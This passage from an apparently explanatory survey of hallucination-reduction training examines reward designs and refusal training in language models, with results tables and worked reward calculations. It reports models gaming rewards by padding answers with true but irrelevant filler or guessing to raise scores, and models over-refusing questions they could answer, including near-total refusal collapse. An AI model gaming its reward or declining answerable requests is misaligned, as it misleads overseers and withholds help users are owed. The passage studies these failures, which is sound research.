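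$H$ is the hallucination rate, and $s$ is the share of the trained model's gain that early stopping reproduces. In the comparison with CHAIR-DPO, early stopping lowered the original model's rate from 14.4% to about 6.3% at equal recall, which is 77% of the gain. The share was 61% for RLAIF-V and 86% for CSR. On 500 other photographs, the three shares were between 58% and 74%. HA-DPO's gain was too small to estimate its share reliably.

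The rest of the gain seems to be a real improvement. At equal recall, RLAIF-V's hallucination rate was four to five points lower than the original model's. On a second test, AMBER, where RLAIF-V had lost little coverage, early stopping reproduced only 20% of its gain, compared with 64% of CHAIR-DPO's and all of CSR's.

Comparing the models at equal length instead of equal recall would have hidden most of this. When Lee stopped the original model at the same number of words as each of these three models, it reproduced at most 22% of the gain on the first 500 photographs. Length-matched preference pairs could fail in a similar way, since descriptions could stay long but mention fewer objects.

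Stopping too soon explains only a small part of the trained models' lost recall. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write longer descriptions, the models recovered 2–9% of it. About 95% of the added object mentions repeated something already in the description.

The three models mostly dropped objects that the original model had named late. They left out 3–7% of the real objects in the first third of the original model's list and 36–51% of those in the last third. Invented objects also tend to appear late in a description. The pattern resembles the five-claim example, where a model that drops its least certain claims loses some true ones along with the false ones.

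Lee then tried to restore the missing objects by adding those that the original model had named with high confidence. This brought recall to within a point of the original model's, but fewer than half of the added objects were in the picture. For CHAIR-DPO, the share of distinct objects named that were invented rose from 7.6% to 25.0%, close to the original model's 26.9%. RLAIF-V kept more of its advantage over the original model, with a share of 21.6%.

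The length of a model's answers depends on more than the length of its training examples. *Less is More* (2024) removed the fifth of an image model's training data that most weakened its ability to end a description, and hallucinations fell by about 23%. When the paper instead removed the least harmful data, the model's descriptions nearly doubled in length, although the average length of the training examples barely changed.

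A similar effect appears in speech recognition after ordinary supervised training. Whisper, a speech-to-text model, sometimes writes words when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) compares it with a version fine-tuned for Malaysian speech, whose training data included recordings without speech. On silent recordings, hallucinations fell from 61.9% to 16.7%, but the share of repeated test phrases or other spoken phrases that the model recovered also fell, from 69.8% to 41.1%. Some of this loss may come from other changes in fine-tuning, but the model seems to have become less likely to write anything.

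Omissions can be easy to prevent when a developer knows what an answer should cover. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning left out some findings when describing chest X-rays using a checklist of 12 possible findings. A follow-up experiment subtracted 0.25 times the share of missing findings from the reward, so leaving out two of the 12 lowered the reward by only about 0.04. Every description then covered all 12 findings, about two more than the control descriptions.

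## Rewarding precision, detail and relevance together

A checklist is practical for chest X-rays because the same 12 findings matter every time, but most questions have no set list of facts that the answer should contain. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, therefore built a reward from three general measures: how accurate an answer is, how many correct facts it gives, and whether a judge prefers it to another answer. They trained Llama-3.1 8B on this reward with GRPO, an on-policy method.

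### What each part of the reward prevents

The model first writes out its reasoning and then gives its answer. If it breaks this format, the reward is −1. Otherwise the reward is

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu B$$

As before, $S$ is the number of supported claims in the answer and $T$ is the total number of claims. $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the second and third parts.

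The first part, which discourages false claims, is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims, so such an answer scores zero.

The second part grows with the number of correct facts, to stop the model from raising its precision by giving only the few facts it is surest of. Because of the logarithm, the first facts count the most. Going from five correct facts to ten adds 0.61 before weighting, while going from 50 to 55 adds only 0.09.

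The third part is meant to prevent answers like the one about Leon Wildes, which consisted mostly of true facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores highly on the first two parts. If it makes 40 claims, all supported, its smoothed precision, $S/(T+1)$, is 0.98, while an answer about Wildes himself with ten supported claims out of 15 gets 0.63.

A judge should prefer the answer about Wildes, but Chen and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.1, so winning the comparison adds only 0.1 to the reward. That is enough to decide between two answers of similar precision, but not to offset a precision gap this large. The third part therefore works only if the model's answers to a question are usually close in precision.

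The judge is the original Llama model, which writes its own answer to the question and then picks the better of the two. The claim counts come from VeriScore. VeriScore's original version takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for this kind of training, so Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

### Results on six benchmarks

Llama 4, a larger Meta model, wrote 7,000 training questions, such as "How does a typical credit card's interest calculation work?" Chen and colleagues used 3,000 of them for SFT and the other 4,000 for either GRPO or DPO on length-matched pairs. The table adds the GRPO model's averages to the earlier ones for SFT and DPO.

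| Llama-3.1 8B | Precision | Detail level | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT and GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The DPO and GRPO models had almost the same precision, but the GRPO model gave more correct facts. GPT-4o also rated the GRPO model's answers above the original model's slightly more than half the time.

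GRPO raised precision by at least 19 points on every benchmark, but detail improved less evenly. On LongFact and FAVA, the number of correct facts barely changed. More than 40% of the total increase came from Factory, a set of unusually hard prompts, where the average rose from 7.8 to 20.2 correct facts. Factory was also the only benchmark on which the trained model won less than half of its comparisons (47.1%). The published 23% increase in detail is probably a little too high, because the original model's six results average 24.1 correct facts, not 23.5, which would make the increase 20%.

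In one example, the models were asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model gave a long list of figures, dates and names, many of them false, and described the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model gave the hospital's address, said it was founded as an almshouse in 1736, and left out most of the doubtful specifics. The original model also invented a yearly number of emergency visits, while the trained model wrote only that the emergency department is among the busiest in the city.

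Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have humans check these results, and that they used VeriScore both to provide the training reward and to measure the outcome. However, they ran VeriScore with different models in training and testing.

### What happened without each part

Chen and colleagues also trained models with different reward weights. Although the design has three parts, their main model uses $\lambda=0$, so it has no separate reward for detail.

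| Weights | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| $\lambda=0$, $\mu=0$ | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| $\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0$ | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| $\lambda=0$, $\mu=0.1$ (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| $\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| $\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

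When smoothed precision was the only reward, the model made less than half as many unsupported claims and more supported ones, but its win rate fell to 43.5%. Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the new facts were barely relevant to the question.

Adding a small reward for detail raised precision and detail further and lowered the win rate to 36.9%. By claim counts alone, this was the most accurate model. But Chen and colleagues read its answers and found that it had added general statements that were true but less relevant. Going from 30 supported claims to 38 adds only about 0.002 to the reward through the detail term, while the rise in precision added about 20 times as much. So the model probably learned to add filler mainly because filler is usually true, though some of the difference between the two runs may be chance.

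Adding the judge's preference to smoothed precision raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, while supported claims fell by one and precision by less than two points. Even without the judge, GRPO's win rate was about six points higher than DPO's, and the judge added another 11. Training on new answers seems to account for some of GRPO's advantage over DPO, but the reward for relevance accounts for more.

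With all three parts of the reward and $\lambda=0.01$, the model gave 13% more correct facts than the main model, and its win rate stayed just above half. At $\lambda=0.1$ it gave 88% more correct facts than it did before training, but it also made more unsupported claims than the other trained models and lost most comparisons. At that weight, multiplying the number of correct facts by about 2.7 adds as much reward as winning the judge's preference.

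### Why training for precision did not shorten the answers

Chen and colleagues write that a model trained only for accuracy learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. This did not happen in their own run with smoothed precision alone, where the model gave 30.0 correct facts per answer, compared with 23.5 before training and 17.5 after SFT.

Part of the reason is the added 1 in the denominator. The model in the earlier example could make five claims, with probabilities of being true of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The table shows its expected scores if it makes the claims most likely to be true first.

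| Claims made | $S/T$ | $S/(T+1)$ | $S/(T+1)+0.1\log(1+S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.475 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.617 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.883 | 0.663 | 0.791 |
| 4 | 0.813 | 0.650 | 0.793 |
| 5 | 0.730 | 0.608 | 0.760 |

Ordinary precision is highest with one claim, but smoothed precision is highest with three. Adding a claim raises smoothed precision whenever the claim's chance of being true is greater than the current score, which is low for very short answers. With a detail weight of 0.1, the best number of claims rises to four.

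Amatya and colleagues make the same point about the main model: even with $\lambda=0$, the reward is higher for answers with more claims when precision is equal. But this effect shrinks quickly as the number of claims grows. At 70% precision, going from five claims to ten raises the score by 0.05, while going from 40 to 80 raises it by less than 0.01. The answers in this experiment averaged about 40 claims, so the added 1 cannot explain much of their length.

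Filler better explains the rest, since trivial true claims raise both kinds of precision. Adding ten general statements, each with a 98% chance of being true, to the three-claim answer raises ordinary precision from 0.88 to 0.96 and smoothed precision from 0.66 to 0.89. Filler would also explain why the win rate fell while the number of correct facts rose.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar reward without the added 1. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B using the average estimated probability that its claims were true as the reward. On LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.72 but recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37. On LongFact, recall rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63. Their experiment also differed from Chen and colleagues' in penalising long answers.

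### Rewarding only answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a much simpler reward. An answer scores 0 if a checker finds anything in it that contradicts a set of retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. The checker, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with eight passages at once, without splitting it into claims. "I don't know" scores 1, as does an answer whose claims the passages neither support nor contradict.

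This reward should favour short answers even more than a precision reward does. In the five-claim example, if the checker is perfect, the chance of scoring 1 is 95% with one claim, 68% with three and 16% with all five. Only the divergence penalty counteracts this preference for short answers.

The formula for the ideal model multiplies the probability of every error-free answer by the same factor, so a short error-free answer gains no advantage over a long one. But short answers are more often error-free. If the original model wrote three-claim and five-claim answers equally often, 81% of its error-free answers would have three claims. With a weak penalty, the trained model would write almost only error-free answers, so about 81% of its answers would have three claims.

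In Chen, Asai and colleagues' tests, training reduced the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to five. Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, while the length-adjusted win rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.9%.

A reward based on VeriScore did worse than the binary reward in the same tests. It reduced the share of false claims on two sets of long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, compared with 37.5% for the binary reward, and the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 42.2%. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model had learned to add irrelevant facts and make broad, obvious statements. This reward seems to have been the share of supported claims, with no judge of relevance, so it is closer to the precision-only run in Chen and colleagues'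 paper, which also lowered the win rate, than to their full reward.

A judge's overall rating cannot simply replace fact-checking. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on that rating alone, the share of false claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 out of 10.

Two details of the training may make the binary reward look safer than it is. With a divergence penalty of 0.001, one of the models learned to give very short, uninformative answers, so Chen, Asai and colleagues raised the penalty to 0.003 to prevent this. They also planned to stop training whenever a general benchmark fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so either they did not apply the rule to that model or the rule took effect too late.

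*Only Say What You Know* compares the two kinds of reward on five sets of long-answer questions, using a score that combines precision and recall. The average score for Llama-3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, neither reward changed the average by more than one point. A supervised method did better on all three models, reaching 71.8 for Llama. This method trains the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then answer from the reliable steps.

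### All-or-nothing rewards without a divergence penalty

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the divergence penalty. An answer scored 1 only if a reference text supported every claim in it. To discourage thin answers, they subtracted up to 0.2 from the score when an answer gave little beyond the minimum.

The answers still shrank. For Qwen3-4B on LongFact, claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7, and correct claims fell from about 20 to 14. On questions about a supplied document, correct claims fell from about seven to four. In biographies, correct claims rose from about five to six, but the model also learned to refuse roughly 30% of the requests.

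The penalty for answers with little detail was probably too small. In the five-claim example, going from one claim to three lowers the chance of an error-free answer by 27 percentage points, which reduces the average reward by 0.27. The extra detail could add at most 0.2.

Wang and colleagues tried two other remedies. One rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but the number of claims barely rose. They suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original model's answers contained so many errors, even though it was told to ignore accuracy. The other compared the number of claims with the original model's. The answers became longer, but they were the least accurate on all three sets of questions.

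### Rewarding the facts that a question calls for

Counting claims treats a fact about Leon Wildes and a fact about immigration law as equally valuable. The same team addressed this in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) by giving each question its own rubric, a list of up to 25 points that a good answer should cover. Two large models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, drafted the lists, and a third merged them. The coverage score depends on how many points the answer covers:

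$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\times\text{share of required points covered}, & \text{if any are missing}\\[2pt] 0.8+0.2\times\text{share of optional points covered}, & \text{if none are missing}\end{cases}$$

An answer that covers every required point scores 0.8 if the rubric has no optional points.

The team compared several rewards on Qwen3-4B. In the table, $G$ is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer has support and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is again a judge's preference. The second reward adapts Chen and colleagues' design, but replaces smoothed precision with $G$. The last coverage column excludes biographies written from memory.

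| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Factual sentences | Coverage, four tests | Coverage, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 16.0 | 45.9% | 48.3% |
| $G$ | 41.2% | 11.7 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| $G+0.1\log(1+S)+0.1B$ | 30.8% | 19.9 | 41.8% | 54.5% |
| $0.5G+0.5C$ | 25.8% | 23.0 | 48.0% | 62.8% |
| $0.5G+0.4C+0.1B$ | 27.3% | 24.9 | 49.9% | 65.3% |
| $C$ | 9.7% | 36.0 | 54.6% | 71.2% |

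Training on $G$ alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers became shorter and covered fewer of the points. Training on $C$ alone did the opposite. The rewards that combined $G$ with a rubric improved both support and coverage, though the share of fully supported answers rose by only four to six percentage points. Long answers are less likely to be fully supported, since a single unsupported sentence disqualifies an answer.

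The team concludes that general rewards for detail and relevance do not fill the gaps in coverage, because the second reward left average coverage below its original level. For Qwen, this conclusion depends on a single test, writing biographies from memory, where coverage fell from about 39% to 4–5% with every reward, including $C$ alone. The other model in the study scored only 5% on this test before any training, so Qwen's original figure may be an error. Without this test, the general rewards raised average coverage from 48.3% to 54.5%, but the rubrics raised it more.

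The results for the other model, a Llama 8B version that DeepSeek trained to reason, support the team's conclusion more clearly. The two rewards that included $G$ but no rubric cut coverage from 36% to between 16% and 22%, and the number of factual sentences from 19 to about nine. With the reward that combined all three parts, coverage rose to 46% and factual sentences fell only to 18. In early runs with $G$ alone, this model's answers shrank so fast that the team added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

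A rubric written by stronger models can include facts that the trained model does not know. Rewarding the model for covering those facts may encourage it to guess, much as fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts does. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by building each checklist from the model's own knowledge. They sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the important true ones, about 11 per question.

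Li and colleagues based a quarter of their main reward on the share of the checklist's facts that the answer gives, and another quarter on how many of the checklist facts it addresses are right. The other half is the estimated truth of all the answer's claims. They also added smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-14B's precision on LongWiki rose from 0.44 to 0.55 and its recall from 0.66 to 0.68. When Li and colleagues started from the chat version of the model, recall on LongFact rose from 0.41 to 0.69 and precision from 0.79 to 0.81. A GPT-4.1 judge preferred the trained chat model's answers 97.6% of the time, but it was instructed to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which are close to what the reward measures.

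*Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to answers based on retrieved documents. Its method rewards a model for including key information that several sources confirm, and the paper reports higher recall and faithfulness to the sources.

### What a model gains by saying less

The rewards differ most in how they treat a full answer with one mistake. Suppose a question requires ten facts. One answer gives nine of them and adds a false claim about something else. The table compares its score with those of three safer answers, assuming perfect checkers and leaving out the judges' preferences and the smaller terms.

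| Answer | $S/T$ | $S/(T+1)$ | Binary | $0.5G+0.4C$ | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine true facts, one false | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Nine true facts | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| One true fact | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| "I don't know" | Undefined | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Every reward rises when the model removes the false claim. Under ordinary precision and the binary reward, the model can then drop eight of the nine true facts without lowering its score. The rubric reward penalises those omissions, but a model that cannot tell which of its ten claims is false would still score higher by giving a single safe fact than by giving all ten. It would score higher even by refusing, unless the refusal triggered the penalty for short answers. Smoothed precision and Li and colleagues' reward both give the full answer with one mistake a higher score than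 the single fact.

For longer answers, smoothed precision loses this advantage. An answer with 30 true facts and three false ones scores 0.88, while one with ten true facts and no false ones scores 0.91. Adding Chen and colleagues' detail term with $\lambda=0.01$ still leaves the shorter answer ahead. With $\lambda=0.1$ the longer answer scores higher, but in their experiments GPT-4o went back to preferring the original model's answers at that weight.

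## Training models to say they do not know

Some rewards for long-form answers unintentionally favour refusals, while other methods reward refusals on purpose. These methods mostly use short questions with one right answer, such as what year Yo-Yo Ma was born, and classify each response as correct, wrong or a refusal such as "I don't know". A refusal helps when it replaces a wrong answer but does harm when the model would have answered correctly. Evaluating such training therefore requires considering the shares of correct, wrong and declined questions together, and ideally the share of declined questions that the model could have answered.

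### When a reward favours answering

Suppose that a correct answer earns $a$, a wrong answer earns $-b$ and declining earns $c$. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, it can expect to earn $pa-(1-p)b$ by answering. Answering is the better choice when this exceeds $c$:

$$pa-(1-p)b>c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{b+c}{a+b}$$

| Scoring rule | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
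|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| SimpleQA with a nine-point penalty | 1 | −9 | 0 | 9/10 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues' binary reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right scores higher on average than a refusal. Under the binary reward in the last row, a refusal scores the same as a correct answer, so answering can never score higher than refusing. A developer who wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$ can give one point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer.

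GRPO pushes the model towards the threshold without giving it its value of $p$, by comparing several responses to the same question. Suppose that a model gives one correct answer, two wrong answers and one refusal. With rewards of +1, −1 and 0 respectively, the average is −0.25. The refusal scores above the average, so training reinforces it, though less than the correct answer. If two answers were correct and one wrong, the average would be +0.25 and training would discourage the refusal.

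Checker mistakes change how likely an answer must be to be right before the model gains by giving it. Suppose a model gets +1 for an accepted answer, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for saying it does not know. If the checker rejects every wrong answer but accepts only 60% of correct ones, the model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above 83%. If the checker accepts half of correct answers or fewer, answering never raises the expected reward. This calculation also leaves out a third option, giving a less specific answer that is more likely to be right.

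### Changing what a refusal earns

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested these rewards with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages, and a larger Llama model judged the answers. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, while the reward for a refusal varied between runs. The shares of declined questions below, and some of the shares of correct answers, were calculated from the other published figures.

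| Training | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the correct answers | | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, refusal earns −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, refusal earns −0.5 | 1/4 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| GRPO, refusal earns 0 (TruthRL) | 1/2 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| GRPO, refusal earns +0.5 | 3/4 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

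Refusals rose with the threshold, as the formula predicts. Raising the threshold from zero to one half removed about half of the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by 3.7 percentage points. Raising it from one half to three quarters was a worse trade-off, because it reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points but correct ones by 6.1. At three quarters, the reward favours declining even questions that the model would probably get right.

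Wei, Yang and colleagues do not report how often TruthRL declined questions that the model could have answered, but the run with a threshold of zero allows a rough estimate. The model from that run almost never declined and answered 60.3% of questions correctly. The TruthRL model declined 24.0%. If it knew as much as the other model, it could have correctly answered about 3.7 percentage points more, or roughly one in seven of the questions it declined. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

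TruthRL reduced correct answers more in a model that knew less. Without the web pages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30.6% of the questions correctly and 48.1% wrongly before training. After TruthRL, it answered 24.9% correctly and 8.7% wrongly, and declined to answer about two thirds. Under the same conditions, Llama's share of correct answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%.

The choice of checker mattered even more. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based check, Llama declined about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right. They attribute this to the rule missing partly correct answers and finer distinctions. Such a checker raises the threshold as described above, possibly beyond what any answer could meet.

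Supervised training on refusals can also make a model decline problems it could previously solve, even in a different subject from its training data. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested their version of R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it never answered correctly in 256 attempts, and to give the true answer to the others. They trained the model on CRAG, but on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it declined 91.3% and solved only 2.4%. The original model had solved 83.0%, so at least 74% of all the problems must have been ones that it solved and the trained model declined. TruthRL declined 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%.

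### Refusals as chosen answers in DPO

Refusals can also go into preference pairs. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, did this with Llama-2 7B Chat and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The method has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question. Count the question as known only if all ten are right.
2. Fine-tune the model on half of the questions, with one of its own correct answers as the target for known questions and a fixed refusal for the others.
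3. Build preference pairs from the other half. For a known question, a correct answer is chosen and the refusal is rejected. For an unknown question, the refusal is chosen and a wrong answer is rejected.
4. Train with DPO, plus an SFT loss on the chosen responses.

Cheng and colleagues added the SFT loss because, with DPO alone, the model sometimes could not write the refusal accurately. This may be a case of likelihood displacement, in which the probability of a chosen response falls during DPO.

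Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, 45.1% of the test questions count as known for the original model. The table's last column combines wrong answers with refusals to answer known questions.

| Llama-2 7B Chat | Correct | Declined, question unknown | Wrong, or declined though known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 37.4% | 29.6% | 33.1% |
| SFT on refusals | 28.6% | 46.2% | 25.2% |
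| SFT, then DPO with refusals | 39.3% | 38.6% | 22.1% |

For SFT, the 25.2% consists of 6.0% wrong answers and 19.2% refusals of known questions, so the model declined about 43% of what it knew. DPO restored many of these answers because it partly trains the model to prefer answering a known question to declining it. The published totals do not divide DPO's 22.1% between errors and unnecessary refusals. However, the model had known the answers to 45.1% of the test questions and answered 39.3% correctly after DPO, so at least 5.8% of all test questions were ones it had known but no longer answered correctly.

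On another dataset, Natural Questions, DPO again gave more correct answers than SFT (20.9% compared with 15.9%) but fewer refusals of unknown questions (45.6% compared with 54.0%). Both versions declined to answer about 98% of questions about invented creatures and objects.

The training data has to match what the model knows. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on questions sorted by what another model, Baichuan2-7B, knew, Llama declined 81% of the questions it had known, and its correct answers fell to 8.9%. A larger model, Llama-2 70B Chat, did better after supervised fine-tuning on data sorted by what it knew itself. It answered 57.8% of questions correctly and 8.7% wrongly, and declined 10.8% despite knowing the answers.

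DPO has no explicit reward for refusing, so the rule that sorts known from unknown questions takes the place of the threshold. Cheng and colleagues' rule treats a question as unknown if even one of ten answers is wrong. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time therefore has a 40% chance of being classed as unknown. As a result, some refusals count as justified even though the model would nearly always get the question right.

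Wei, Yang and colleagues used an almost opposite rule in a DPO comparison on CRAG. They made refusal the preferred response only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so a question with a 1% success rate had a 92% chance of counting as known. After this training, Llama-3.1 8B answered 50.5% of questions correctly and 43.7% wrongly, and declined 5.8%, slightly less than before training. Repeating the procedure with new answers improved the results for three rounds, to 57.5% correct, 29.5% wrong and 13.0% declined, but errors rose to 33.9% in the fourth. The lenient rule probably explains part of the gap between DPO and TruthRL, so the gap does not measure the benefit of on-policy training alone.

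*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses preference pairs to correct excessive refusals after supervised fine-tuning, in models that answer questions about images.

A more direct way to count unnecessary refusals is to ask each declined question again. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) does this in two passes. The model may decline questions in the first pass and is prompted in the second to answer every question it declined. The number of correct answers in the second pass indicates how often the model declined a question it could have answered, although some of those answers may be lucky guesses.

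Learned refusals can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from all test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend keeping the instruction in the prompt when the model is in use.

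### KnowRL's reward and results

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, combined a reward for refusing with a check on the model's reasoning. They used GRPO on models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. The reward has three parts:

$$R=r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{correct}}+r_{\text{fact}}$$

The format part is +1 if the response separates reasoning from answer as required, and −1 otherwise. The correctness part is +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. The fact part is the share of factual statements in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports. GPT-4o-mini checks both the answers and the facts.

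With the correctness part alone, answering earns $3p-1$ on average and refusing earns 1, so the threshold is two thirds. Adding the fact part doesn't change this threshold if the reasoning is equally factual whether or not the model answers. But Amatya and colleagues describe the fact part as applying only to wrong answers. In that case, a wrong answer with fully supported reasoning would lose nothing, and the threshold would drop to one half.

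Ren and colleagues tested KnowRL on 300 SimpleQA questions. Before the training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of a larger one, gave five correct answers and 234 wrong ones, and declined 61 questions. After it, the model gave five correct answers and 173 wrong ones, and declined 122. The reported 20-point fall in the error rate therefore comes entirely from the model declining more questions.

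Correct answers fell in some of the other tests. When Ren and colleagues sampled five responses to each question, the study's other model, Skywork-OR1-7B, fell from 7.1% to 3.3% correct on a Chinese version of SimpleQA, and its refusals rose from 35.0% to 68.3%.

Most of the change on SimpleQA came from the correctness part of the reward. The original DeepSeek model had an error rate of 78.0%. Training with the full reward lowered it to 57.7%, and training with only the format and correctness parts lowered it to 60.7%. Checking the reasoning did not by itself teach the model to decline, since the error rate rose to 80.7% with only the format and fact parts.

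Ren and colleagues also changed the reward for refusing from +1 to −1, which lowered the threshold from two thirds to zero. The refusal rate first rose and then fell back to 20.3%, its level before training. They interpret this as reward hacking, since the model had learned to guess to raise its score.

A DPO comparison in the same study fits the earlier evidence on unfamiliar facts. The chosen responses came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model than the 7B model being trained. After training, the 7B model's correct answers rose from 5 to 12, but its wrong answers also rose, from 234 to 264, and its refusals fell from 61 to 24.

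### When KnowRL was trained again

Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL five times with different settings. The paper's procedure begins with a "cold start", a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, is ten times as high in the released code as in the paper. The table shows the share of questions the model declined during training.

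| Training run | First fifth | Third fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, paper's settings | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No cold start, paper's settings | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| No cold start, paper's settings, corrected fact check | 7.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| No cold start, released settings | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Cold start, released settings | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |

Four of the five runs ended with the model declining 97–100% of the questions. The released code left out a formatting marker, which kept the fact checker from finding facts in two fifths of the responses. The third run corrected this error, but the model still declined almost every question. Only combining the cold start with the paper's learning rate prevented this collapse.

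The run that avoided the collapse declined almost nothing, so it did not learn to recognise what it did not know. The cold start had already reduced refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on a test of 300 questions. The average reward settled near −0.64, although refusing every question would have earned +1 from the correctness part of the reward alone.

GRPO may have difficulty changing how often a model declines to answer when it almost never or almost always does so. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model writes, and it can compare refusing with answering only when a group of responses to the same question contains both. If a model declines 0.2% of the time and writes eight responses to each question, fewer than 2% of the groups contain a refusal. If it declines nearly always, most groups contain no answers.

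Amatya and colleagues also trained a model with FAITH, which shows the first of these problems. FAITH estimates whether the model knows each answer and rewards appropriate refusals. But its supervised fine-tuning stage uses short correct answers as targets, and the trained model almost never declined to answer, even though the estimator classed 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the test set.

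Amatya and colleagues also tested the KnowRL model that Ren and colleagues had released, using 500 SimpleQA questions.

| | Original model | Released KnowRL model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 440 | 33 |
| Declined | 51 (10.2%) | 465 (93.0%) |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.00% | 5.71% |

The published score rose from 1.92 to 4.56, so the gain held up by the paper's own measure. But the score rose because the model attempted 35 questions instead of 449, even though it got seven fewer right. With so few attempts, one more correct answer would have raised the score to 8.57%. In the same study, the model trained with FLAME, which does not reward refusals, also declined slightly more SimpleQA questions than its base model.

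A model that is right 2% of the time should decline nearly every question under a two-thirds threshold, and the released model did avoid 407 wrong answers. SimpleQA cannot show whether the model would still answer easier questions when it knows the answers.

### Do tests reward guessing?

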